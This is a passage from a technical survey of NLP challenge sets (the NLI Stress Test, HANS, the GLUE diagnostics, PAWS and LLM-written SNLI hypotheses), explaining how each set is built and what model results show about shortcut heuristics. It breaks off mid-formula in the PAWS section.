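The pairs are also simpler than ordinary ones because only one word changes. There are no added clauses or changes in sentence structure, and there is little doubt whether the two sentences describe the same event. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare the meanings of two words in otherwise identical sentences, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles pairs that differ in several ways at once.

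### Adding a phrase that changes nothing

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first analyzed the errors that NLI models make. They then wrote programs to generate three groups of large test sets for the most common causes of those errors. The competence tests cover antonyms and reasoning about numbers. The distraction tests add an irrelevant phrase to one of the sentences. The noise test adds spelling errors.

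The distraction tests are unusual because the correct label is never in doubt. The added phrase is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. If T is a tautology, "H and T" is true exactly when the hypothesis H is true, so a premise has the same relation to "H and T" as to H. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, a later paper on the same tests, illustrates them with the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete".

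The word-overlap part adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which lowers the proportion of words that the two sentences share. The length part adds the same phrase five times to the end of the premise. The negation part adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. For the spelling part, *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes a program that picks a random word in the hypothesis and either swaps two adjacent letters or replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In the antonym part, the edit does change the meaning. For example, "I hate the Cinderella story" contradicts "I love the Cinderella story".

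The table gives the best accuracy on each part in the re-test by Gupta and colleagues.

| Part | Change | Matched genres (%) | Mismatched genres (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, swapped letters | one word of the hypothesis | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Spelling, neighbouring key | one word of the hypothesis | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| Length | five tautologies after the premise | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Antonym | a word gives way to its opposite | 89.1 | 88.4 |
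| Word overlap | one tautology after the hypothesis | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Negation | one tautology with "not" after the hypothesis | 76.8 | 77.4 |

These models have an in-domain accuracy of about 91%. Random spelling errors and antonyms now reduce their accuracy only slightly. Accuracy is about eight points lower on the word-overlap part and about fourteen points lower on the negation part, where adding a meaningless phrase turns roughly one correct answer in seven into a wrong one.

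The strangeness of "and false is not true" can't be the only reason that adding it lowers accuracy, because the length part contains five times as much strange text and lowers accuracy by only a point or two. The position of the phrase seems to matter more. Extra words in a premise give the model more text to search but don't remove any support for the hypothesis, whereas extra words in a hypothesis look like a claim that the premise doesn't support. In the training data, workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding unsupported details, so such details are usually a good reason to doubt an entailment, but a model has to recognise that this particular addition needs no support.

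The negation phrase is added in the same position as the word-overlap phrase and is only one word longer, but the best score on the negation part is about six points lower. The likely cause is the word "not". The hypothesis-only analysis showed that negation words are among the strongest signs of contradiction in MNLI. The negation part adds one to every hypothesis, whatever the label, so the word no longer helps predict the label, but a model may still respond to it. The six-point gap is an approximate measure of this effect because the best scores on the two parts may come from different models.

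Scores on the negation and word-overlap parts of the Stress Test are also less reliable than most. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of their models ten times with different random seeds. After they adjusted for the size of the test sets, the larger BERT model's scores varied nine times as much on the negation part as on MNLI, and ten times as much on the word-overlap part. The variation on SNLI-hard and on the length part was only 1.3 to 1.4 times that on MNLI. Every pair in the negation part ends in the same words, so a small change in how a model treats those words can alter many answers at once.

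The good results on spelling apply to random errors. An attack program such as DeepWordBug looks for the words that most affect a model's answer and edits their letters until the answer changes. Such attacks have high reported success rates, but they often damage the example. When a researcher in Gupta's group checked edited MNLI pairs by hand, 17% of those from DeepWordBug were incomprehensible or too unclear to label. For TextFooler, which replaces whole words with supposed synonyms, the figure was 35%. The appended tautologies are cruder, but they cannot change the correct answer.

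### Distractor sentences as a test for QNLI

None of the eight main challenge sets was built for QNLI, so researchers have turned to adversarial SQuAD, in which Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to a paragraph. The distractor resembles an answer to the question but does not give it. For example, if the question is "Which city hosted the 1996 Summer Olympics?", a distractor might be "The city of Chicago hosted the 1998 winter championships." It names a city, an event and a year, and shares several words with the question, but the event and year are different, so it does not answer the question.

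Swayamdipta and colleagues made QNLI pairs from these distractors in 2020, but Gupta and colleagues found no public copy, so they rebuilt the set by extracting the last sentence of each altered paragraph. The sentences in ordinary QNLI negative pairs also share words with their questions, but they come from normal Wikipedia paragraphs and nobody wrote them to look like answers.

Every distractor has the same correct label, so the test measures only how often a classifier rejects a misleading sentence. A classifier that always answered "no" would get every distractor right, which can distort comparisons. The language model Mistral-7B, which Gupta and colleagues prompted with a few solved examples, scores 71.3% on the distractors but only 55.8% on QNLI itself, hardly better than guessing. A tendency to answer "no" would explain both scores. The 79.7% that the 737-million-weight T5 scores in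 the re-test is easier to interpret. T5 still accepts about one distractor in five, but it must also be good at recognising real answers, because it scores 94.4% on QNLI's balanced test.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak tested whether hypotheses written by language models contain the same regularities as those Bowman and colleagues paid workers to write for SNLI. If the regularities came from people taking shortcuts in a dull task, a language model might avoid them. The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama-2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version), Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the instructions written for the SNLI workers and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the premises in the training set and all those in the development set.

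They first checked 300 pairs from each source by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They left out PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77.0% of its labels. The other three models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label, so the models had not simply copied SNLI. Each final training set had 133,629 pairs.

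Proebsting and Poliak then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses from each source and tested it on the hypotheses from all four. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Hypotheses used for training | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

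The hypotheses from all three language models reveal their labels more often than the human ones do. GPT-4 produced the most accurate pairs, and their labels were also the most predictable from the hypothesis alone. A filter like the one used for SNLI-hard, but with BERT instead of fastText, would leave only 4% of GPT-4's pairs, or about 260 of the 6,525 in the evaluation set.

GPT-4's hypotheses also seem to show the same patterns as the SNLI workers', in a stronger form. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses labels 88% of GPT-4's correctly, sixteen points more than on SNLI. The words that give away the label are similar too, with general terms such as "person" in entailments, intentions and emotions in neutral sentences, and incompatible activities in contradictions. However, the models were more repetitive than people. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of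 GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if contradictions make up a third of the set. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Other frequent words, including "couch", come from the examples in the prompt, much as "animals outdoors" seems to have spread from the instructions to the human workers.

All three language models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did not filter the examples afterwards, so their result applies to unedited output. Even so, label accuracy did not reveal the problem. GPT-4's data were labelled more accurately than SNLI, but a classifier trained on them could get nearly every label right without learning to read the premise.

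## Tests built from templates and grammatical categories: HANS and the GLUE diagnostics

Filtering and editing start from pairs that workers wrote for SNLI and MNLI. Those workers rarely wrote pairs in which the hypothesis contains only words from the premise but does not follow from it. To get such pairs, McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence templates and had a program fill in the nouns and verbs. Their test, HANS, has a thousand examples for each of thirty templates. The GLUE diagnostic set covers 33 categories of grammar, logic and knowledge, but many of them contain only a few dozen handwritten pairs.

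### Three heuristics, nested inside each other

HANS tests for three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. A classifier that uses one of them predicts entailment from where the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, regardless of what the sentences mean.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair it gets right | Pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
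| Subsequence | a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | a premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

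The subsequence heuristic is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because copying an unbroken run of words from the premise is one way of reusing its words. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because a complete clause is also an unbroken run. But an unbroken run is not always a constituent. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" do not form a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

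A model that relies on lexical overlap will therefore get all three pairs in the last column wrong, while a model that relies only on the constituent heuristic will get just the bottom one wrong. To keep the three parts of the test separate, McCoy and colleagues allowed no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence part to be a constituent of the premise.

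### From thirty templates to 30,000 pairs

One template for the subsequence part has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A pair built from it might be "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it leads to the right label and five where it leads to the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them entailments.

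Templates can easily produce nonsense. If a template paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis simply because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by choosing nouns that are plausible with all the verbs, mostly words for people such as doctors, lawyers and tourists.

HANS also limits its choice of verbs to make sure that the training data covers the grammar being tested. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly know this if it had only seen "believed" with a person as its object, never a clause. Templates of this kind therefore use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the template needs.

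HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, "non-entailment", because the two are hard to tell apart in some pairs. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral. But the premise suggests that the help went only one way, so an annotator could reasonably choose contradiction. To score a model trained on three labels, McCoy and colleagues took its top label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They got nearly the same results when they added the probabilities of those two labels, and when they merged the labels before training.

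### Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs

Let A_ent be a model's accuracy on the entailed pairs and A_non its accuracy on the non-entailed ones. Each group makes up half the test, so

A_HANS = (A_ent + A_non) / 2.

A model that always answers "entailment" has an accuracy of 100% on entailed pairs (A_ent) and 0% on non-entailed pairs (A_non), which average to 50%. The heuristics fail only on the non-entailed pairs, so A_non indicates whether a model relies on them. A high A_non is meaningful only if A_ent is also high, because a model that always answers "non-entailment" gets every non-entailed pair right.

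Many papers report only the overall HANS accuracy, A_HANS. Since half the pairs are entailed and accuracy on them cannot exceed 100%, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs must be at least 2 × A_HANS − 100. RoBERTa-base's total of 71.2%, for example, means it gets at least 42.4% of the non-entailed pairs right, and probably not much more if it labels nearly all the entailed ones correctly.

The 50% floor also makes the gap a poor way to compare models on HANS. Two models that answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap behave identically on HANS, but if their in-domain accuracies are 92% and 74%, their gaps are 42 and 24 points. The results of Gupta and colleagues include a similar case. Among their MNLI-trained models, the 125-million-weight OPT has the smallest gap on the subsequence part, but its in-domain accuracy is only 74.4%, and its 56.1% on the subsequence part is not much better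 than always answering "entailment".

### Results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. They chose three because the way each processes a sentence might favour one of the heuristics. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar that it receives with the words. The fourth was the smaller BERT model. In the table, the columns for the three heuristics give accuracy on non-entailed pairs only, and the total is the average over all six groups of pairs.

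| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | Lexical overlap, non-entailed (%) | Subsequence, non-entailed (%) | Constituent, non-entailed (%) | HANS total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

BERT gets nearly all the entailed pairs right but only 12% of the non-entailed pairs, where random guessing would get half right. Together, these results give a total of 55%, slightly better than guessing.

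DAM could not distinguish the word-order pairs, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", because it does not represent word order. ESIM has access to word order but did no better. SPINN had the lowest MNLI accuracy of the four models but did best on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, probably because its parse trees keep "the lawyer" and "danced" in separate phrases.

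BERT's scores vary widely between templates. In the lexical overlap part, it correctly rejects 39% of the non-entailed pairs with "and", such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that simply swap subject and object. It also wrongly rejects 23% of the entailed pairs with "and", compared with at most 2% for any other entailed template in that part. The 39% therefore seems to come partly from a general tendency to reject pairs with "and" rather than from correctly identifying who did what.

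BERT is also inconsistent on conditional sentences. Given "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", it correctly rejects the inference to "The senators ran" about half the time. It always correctly accepts the corresponding inference from a "because" clause, so it has learned something about these connecting words. But given "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it always wrongly accepts "The doctors resigned". It has apparently learned that the clause after "unless" may be false, but not that the truth of the main clause depends on it.

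The template for clauses after words such as "if" and "unless" supplies about 60% of BERT's correct answers on non-entailed constituent pairs, so a different choice of five templates could have changed the score considerably. With 5,000 non-entailed pairs in each part, HANS has very little sampling error in the usual sense, but generating more pairs from the same templates would not make it more representative of English. BERT also scores lower on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates they chose may just be harder.

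People find some HANS sentences hard too. "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" has no comma after "presented", so a reader at first thinks the actors presented the professors. McCoy and colleagues tested a sample of HANS on Mechanical Turk workers and on three linguists who didn't know the project. The linguists got 97% right. The workers got 76%, even after the exclusion of 105 of the 200 workers for failing simple control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. In another study, workers from the same platform got 92% on MNLI.

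However, the workers were right about as often on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes did not favour "entailment". The models got almost all the entailed pairs right and almost all the non-entailed ones wrong. The linguists' score also shows that very few of the dataset's labels can be wrong.

### Results for newer models

The table breaks down the best HANS scores from the re-test by Gupta and colleagues, all from models trained on SNLI. The last column uses the lower bound derived above.

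| Part of HANS | BERT in 2019 (%) | Best newer model | Its accuracy (%) | BERT, non-entailed (%) | Newer model, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 55.5 | T5, 11 billion weights | 98.9 | 16 | at least 97.8 |
| Subsequence | 51.5 | T5, 3 billion weights | 70.3 | 4 | at least 40.6 |
| Constituent | 57.0 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 71.2 | 16 | at least 42.4 |

In every part of HANS, all four models from 2019 correctly labeled at least 93% of the entailed pairs. If the newer models do as well on those pairs, they get between 41% and 49% of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs right. This is much better than BERT, but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

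These scores also show why the 98.9% that Gupta and colleagues print for HANS as a whole must be wrong. The three parts are equal in size, so even an imaginary model that matched the best score on every part would reach only

(98.9 + 70.3 + 71.2) / 3 = 240.4 / 3 ≈ 80.1%.

The best scores come from three different models, so the true best total is probably lower. A program probably caused the error by taking the maximum over the parts of a test as well as over the models. The same table gives 99.6% for a full set of edited film reviews, which is exactly the score on the easier of its two halves. The mistake makes HANS look solved to anyone who takes only the summary row from the table.

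### Why word order became easy and embedded clauses did not

To label the lexical overlap pairs correctly, a model has to distinguish who did what to whom. BERT probably had this information in 2019. McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg's finding that the same pretrained network does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet after training on MNLI, BERT got 0% on subject–object swaps. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI's examples were not enough for BERT to learn how this information bears on entailment.

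Newer models apparently make that connection from the same kind of training data, even when they aren't large. DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million weights, scores 98.5% on the lexical overlap part after training on MNLI. Since BERT is not much smaller, better pretraining is a more likely explanation than size.

A model with 98.9% must be doing something better than rejecting any hypothesis whose words are in a different order from the premise, at least on HANS's simple sentences. That shortcut handles the swaps but fails on passives in both directions. It would wrongly reject "The tourists supported the authors" as a consequence of "The authors were supported by the tourists", and wrongly accept "The senators recommended the managers" as a consequence of "The senators were recommended by the managers". McCoy and colleagues print one example for each of the ten lexical overlap templates, and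 the shortcut gets seven of them right, for a score of about 70%.

Many of the subsequence pairs also require a model to identify who did what. A model that can identify who saw the doctors in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" should also be able to identify who danced in "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the second example, though, the wrong hypothesis, "The lawyer danced", appears word for word in the premise. The models seem to treat an exact copy as strong evidence of entailment, even where they could determine that the premise does not entail it.

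A further result in the re-test supports this. Gupta and colleagues also trained the 11-billion-weight T5 on WANLI, an NLI set that crowd workers and a language model wrote together. Its score on the subsequence part rose to 97.8%, so the network is capable of handling these sentences and the SNLI training data had failed to bring this out. On the constituent part the same model reached only 79.1%. (Its in-domain accuracy on WANLI is 78.3%, below the 85% that a model needed for the table above.)

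The constituent pairs remain harder, probably because grammar is not enough to label them. "The president remembered that the actors performed" entails that the actors performed. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker. The two premises have the same structure, and the labels differ only because "remembered", in its ordinary sense, implies that the clause after it is true, while "said" does not. There are similar contrasts between "because" and "unless", "and" and "or", and "certainly" and "probably".

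In each case the deciding word is in the premise, outside the part that the hypothesis copies. A model has to work out how that word affects the truth of the copied clause. A model gets little practice at this from SNLI, since people describing a photo rarely have reason to write "unless" or "supposedly". Breaking NLI also depends on the meaning of single words, and models have nearly solved it, but there the deciding word differs between the two sentences and is much harder to overlook.

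### The GLUE diagnostics by category

HANS shows that a model fails on "unless" in sentences about senators and professors. It doesn't test numbers, pronouns or general knowledge, and its sentences are shorter and plainer than most real ones. The GLUE diagnostic set covers a wider range of phenomena, and Gupta and colleagues report the best accuracy for each of its tags. The table lists about half of the tags.

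| Tag | What the label depends on | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genitives and partitives | possessives and phrases with "of" | 95.0 |
| Universal | words such as "all" and "every" | 94.4 |
| Double negation | two negatives that cancel out | 94.1 |
| Nominalization | a verb used as a noun, as in "arrive" and "arrival" | 92.9 |
| Conjunction | "and" | 87.5 |
| Upward monotone | contexts in which a broader term keeps the sentence true | 79.4 |
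| Negation | "not" and similar words | 76.8 |
| Conditionals | "if" and similar words | 75.0 |
| Common sense | everyday knowledge | 70.0 |
| Factivity | whether a verb such as "know" implies that its clause is true | 68.6 |
| World knowledge | facts about the world | 66.4 |
| Non-monotone | contexts in which neither a broader nor a narrower term is safe | 63.3 |
| Intervals and numbers | quantities and ranges | 63.2 |
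| Active and passive | who did what after a change between active and passive | 62.8 |
| Disjunction | "or" | 47.4 |
| Downward monotone | contexts in which a narrower term keeps the sentence true | 30.0 |

The best accuracy varies far more by phenomenon, where it ranges over 65 points, than by text source. When Gupta and colleagues split the set by source, it ranges only from 65.2% on Reddit posts to 75.0% on news, with Wikipedia, research papers and invented sentences in between.

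The best score on active and passive sentences in the GLUE diagnostic set is surprisingly low, since the best models make almost no mistakes on the passives in HANS. Part of the reason may be that the diagnostic set separates neutral from contradiction. A model that correctly predicts that "The actor was helped by the judge" does not entail "The actor helped the judge" still has to choose between those two labels, a distinction McCoy and colleagues left out of HANS because they considered it too unclear. Longer sentences probably add to the difficulty. A near-perfect score on a template does not guarantee a good score on the same construction in more natural text.

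The low score on "or" agrees better with HANS, where BERT got 1% on the template with "or". "Anna plays the piano and the violin" entails "Anna plays the piano", but replacing "and" with "or" reverses the entailment. "Anna plays the piano" entails "Anna plays the piano or the violin", and the longer sentence doesn't entail the shorter one. A model that has learned to accept shorter hypotheses and doubt longer ones will get both "or" pairs wrong.

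### Downward monotone contexts

The same kind of reversal explains the lowest score in the table. A slot in a sentence S(…) is upward monotone if S(X) entails S(Y) whenever every X is a Y, as with "dogs" and "animals". It is downward monotone if S(Y) entails S(X) whenever every X is a Y.

"The shelter has dogs" entails "The shelter has animals", so the slot in "The shelter has …" is upward monotone. Adding "no" reverses the direction of entailment. "The shelter has no animals" entails "The shelter has no dogs", but a shelter with no dogs may have cats. "Without" and "never" also create downward monotone contexts, as does "every" for the noun that follows it. In a context such as "exactly three dogs", neither a more general noun nor a more specific one is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

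SNLI workers tended to generalise when writing entailments and to add detail when writing neutral sentences, so a model can learn that a more general hypothesis follows from the premise and a more specific one does not. Downward monotone contexts, such as negation, reverse this rule. A model that still applies it will label the step from "no animals" to "no dogs" neutral when it is an entailment, and the step from "no dogs" to "no animals" an entailment when it is neutral.

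The scores match what this rule would produce. The best accuracy is 79.4% on upward monotone contexts, where the rule works, 63.3% on non-monotone ones, and 30.0% on downward monotone ones, where it fails. None of the accurate models, including the 11-billion-parameter T5, beats random guessing on downward monotone contexts.

Language models may also have difficulty treating downward monotone contexts as a single category. English allows "any" and "ever" in most of these contexts but not in ordinary positive statements, so "No student has any money" is fine and "The student has any money" is not. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the parts of several language models that are responsible for following this rule. They ran a model on two sentences that differ in one word, such as "no" and "the", copied the activity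 of one component from one run into the other, and measured how much the probability of "any" or "ever" changed.

Kumon and Yanaka repeated this for eight constructions, including sentences with "no", "if" and "only", and found no mechanism common to all of them. But the models used the same few components in all seven constructions where they had to link a word such as "who" to the verb it belongs with. This fits the NLI results, where models have become good at identifying who did what but remain poor at reversed inferences. The link is loose, though, because these models were predicting the next word and had no NLI training, and because "any" also occurs in questions, which are not downward monotone.

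### How few pairs some categories hold

The categories are small, and their sizes can be estimated from the printed percentages. On downward monotone contexts, the 11-billion-weight T5 trained on SNLI scores 23.33%, or 7 correct answers out of 30, and the best score in the table is 30.0%, or 9 out of 30. The 47.4% on disjunction fits 18 out of 38, and the 95.0% on genitives fits 19 out of 20. In a category of 20 pairs, one more mistake lowers the score by five points.

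With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 17% to 48% for downward monotone contexts, 33% to 63% for disjunction, and 76% to 99% for genitives. The difference between genitives and the two lowest categories is therefore real, but the order of those two is uncertain, as is most of the ranking in the middle of the table.

Each figure is also the highest score among many models, and in a small category the top score is often partly due to luck. The scores above 90% therefore probably overestimate how well those models would do on new pairs of the same kind. The same bias makes the low scores more convincing, since none of the accurate models got more than 9 of the 30 downward monotone pairs right.

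## Word-scrambled paraphrases: PAWS and classifiers trained on Quora questions

Accurate models trained on SNLI or MNLI now rarely confuse "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors", but classifiers trained on QQP still confuse questions that differ in the same way. PAWS consists largely of such pairs. The best QQP classifiers are right about half the time on its Quora part, which is worse than answering "not a paraphrase" every time.

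### Why Quora's questions teach word overlap

Most non-paraphrases in QQP are related questions on the same topic, and two related questions usually differ in several words. A classifier can therefore label many pairs correctly by comparing vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model that represents each question by its single words and adjacent word pairs, and accepts two questions as paraphrases if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.5. It scores 83.2% on QQP, compared with 63% for always answering "no" and 90.5% for the pretrained model BERT.

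When two QQP questions contain exactly the same words, they are usually paraphrases. Tu and colleagues give the example of "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", where the order doesn't matter. They counted 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings, more than the earlier estimate of about 200.

### How a program scrambles a sentence

To build PAWS, Zhang and colleagues took questions from QQP and sentences from Wikipedia and used a program to reorder the words in each. The program had to find an order that still reads as English, because a random shuffle would mostly produce nonsense, which a classifier could reject without understanding either sentence.

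The program first tags each word with its part of speech, using separate tags for names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template, which the program refills from left to right with the original words, using each word once and only where its tag fits. In "Can a bad person become good?", only the two adjectives share a tag, so the only other way to fill the template is "Can a good person become bad?"

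Longer sentences can be refilled in many ways. A language model scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the 100 best at each step. From the finished sentences it takes the best one that differs from the original. If s is the original, s′ the new sentence and LM the log-likelihood that the language model assigns, the program accepts s′ only if

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0.

With natural logarithms, this means the new sentence must be at least a twentieth as probable as the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed. Zhang and colleagues also discarded nearly all swaps that just reversed a list, such as "A and B" becoming "B and A", because these were so common.

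### Back-translation and human judgement

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning. Human raters later judged 67% of the Quora swaps and 88% of the Wikipedia swaps to be non-paraphrases. A model could score well on a set with so few paraphrases by always answering "no", so Zhang and colleagues used a second method to produce paraphrases. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back into English, keeping the five best translations in each direction, for up to 25 new versions of each sentence. One resulting pair is "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia."

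They kept a back-translation only if its word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with those of the original. They also measured how far the order had changed. A program matches each word with its counterpart in the other sentence, takes every pair of matches, and calculates the share that cross:

inversion rate = crossed pairs / all pairs of matches.

The sentence about the tour has eight words and so 28 pairs of matches. Moving "in 1953" to the front makes 11 of them cross, for a rate of 0.39. The program matches the first "in" of one sentence with the first "in" of the other. Zhang and colleagues required only that half of the selected sentence pairs have a rate above 0.02, and many of the paraphrases therefore keep almost the same word order.

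People checked the results in two rounds. In the first, annotators read each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. In the second, five raters judged whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. One pair was excluded after a three-to-two vote: "Why is 20th-century music so different from 21st-century music?" and "Why is 21st-century music so different from 20th-century music?" Among the remaining swapped pairs, individual raters agreed with the majority 95.8% of the time for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia, so few of the labels are in doubt.

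For Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods. If scrambling a sentence produces s₂, which has a different meaning, and back-translating it produces s₁′, which has the same meaning, then s₂ and s₁′ form a non-paraphrase pair whose words do not match exactly. Without such pairs, a model could learn the opposite shortcut, that sentences with identical words differ in meaning. For a similar reason, the training data keep some pairs of identical sentences, about 8% of the corpus, which arose when annotators corrected a scrambled sentence back into its source.

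| | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Quora questions | Wikipedia sentences |
| Methods | swapping | swapping and back-translation |
| Training pairs | 11,988 | 49,401 |
| Evaluation pairs | 677 | 8,000 for development, 8,000 for testing |
| Share of paraphrases | 31.3% | 44.2% |
| Score for always answering "no" | 68.7% | 55.8% |

PAWS-QQP has no back-translations because the translation system did poorly on Quora questions. Its paraphrases are word swaps that happened to leave the meaning unchanged. Another 30,397 word-swapped pairs from Wikipedia serve as extra training data, and only 9.6% of them are paraphrases.

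The two sentences in every PAWS non-paraphrase pair share most of their words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers the reverse case, paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

### First results, with and without PAWS training data

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP alone and then on QQP and PAWS-QQP together. The table gives accuracy in percent. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that encodes each question separately.

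| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DAM | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Adding the 12,000 pairs, about 3% of the training data, raises BERT's PAWS accuracy from 33.5% to 85.0% and leaves its QQP accuracy at 90.5%. The first four models in the table still score below the 68.7% for always answering "no", even after the extra training. The bag-of-words model gains one point, as expected of a model with almost no access to word order.

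The results of training and testing on PAWS-Wiki suggest that a model must be sensitive to word order to learn from these pairs. The bag-of-words model scores 55.8%, exactly the majority baseline, so word counts alone do not help it identify paraphrases. DAM, which also ignores word order, scores 57.1%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, which depends on the surrounding words, its score rose to 68.6%. DIIN scores 88.6% and BERT 90.4%. DIIN has only 590,000 weights, less than a hundredth of BERT's, so a model does not need to be a large pretrained network to learn sensitivity to word order if the training examples depend on it.

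Some of what a model learns from Quora pairs carries over to Wikipedia pairs, and the reverse is also true. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, not on its classification threshold. DIIN trained on QQP alone reaches 46.0% on PAWS-Wiki, about the level of a random ranking. Adding Quora's scrambled pairs to its training raises this to 70.5%, and adding Wikipedia's own pairs raises it to 92.9%. In the other direction, Wikipedia pairs raise its result on PAWS-QQP from 32.4% to 58.5%, or 70.6% with the extra swapped pairs. The model has learned something general about word order, but it also seems to need examples from the kind of text it is tested on.

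Zhang and colleagues labelled 656,000 further Wikipedia pairs without human raters by treating every swap as a non-paraphrase and every back-translation as a paraphrase. The raters' judgements imply that about 12% of the swaps and 5% of the back-translations are mislabelled this way. Training on these pairs before the human-labelled ones still raised ESIM from 67.2% to 81.9% on PAWS-Wiki, though BERT gained only 1.5 points.

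The scrambled questions in PAWS-QQP are harder to learn than HANS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose slowly and only approached 90% with all the data. HANS examples come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS-QQP examples average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. BERT and RoBERTa both become less accurate on PAWS-QQP as the sentences get longer.

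### Worse than always answering "no"

When trained only on QQP, the best of the 19 models in the re-test by Gupta and colleagues labels 50.9% of PAWS-QQP pairs correctly. A baseline that always answers "not a paraphrase" would get 68.7% if the 677 evaluation pairs contain the same share of paraphrases as the whole set. They probably contain fewer, because Zhang and colleagues removed pairs of identical sentences from the evaluation data but left them in the training data. If such pairs make up 8% of the Quora training data, the baseline would get about 74%. The best model therefore scores about 18 to 23 points below the baseline.

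An accuracy this low also gives an estimate of how many non-paraphrases the model accepts. Let π be the share of paraphrases in the test, s the share of paraphrases that a model accepts, and t the share of non-paraphrases that it rejects. Its accuracy is

A = π·s + (1 − π)·t.

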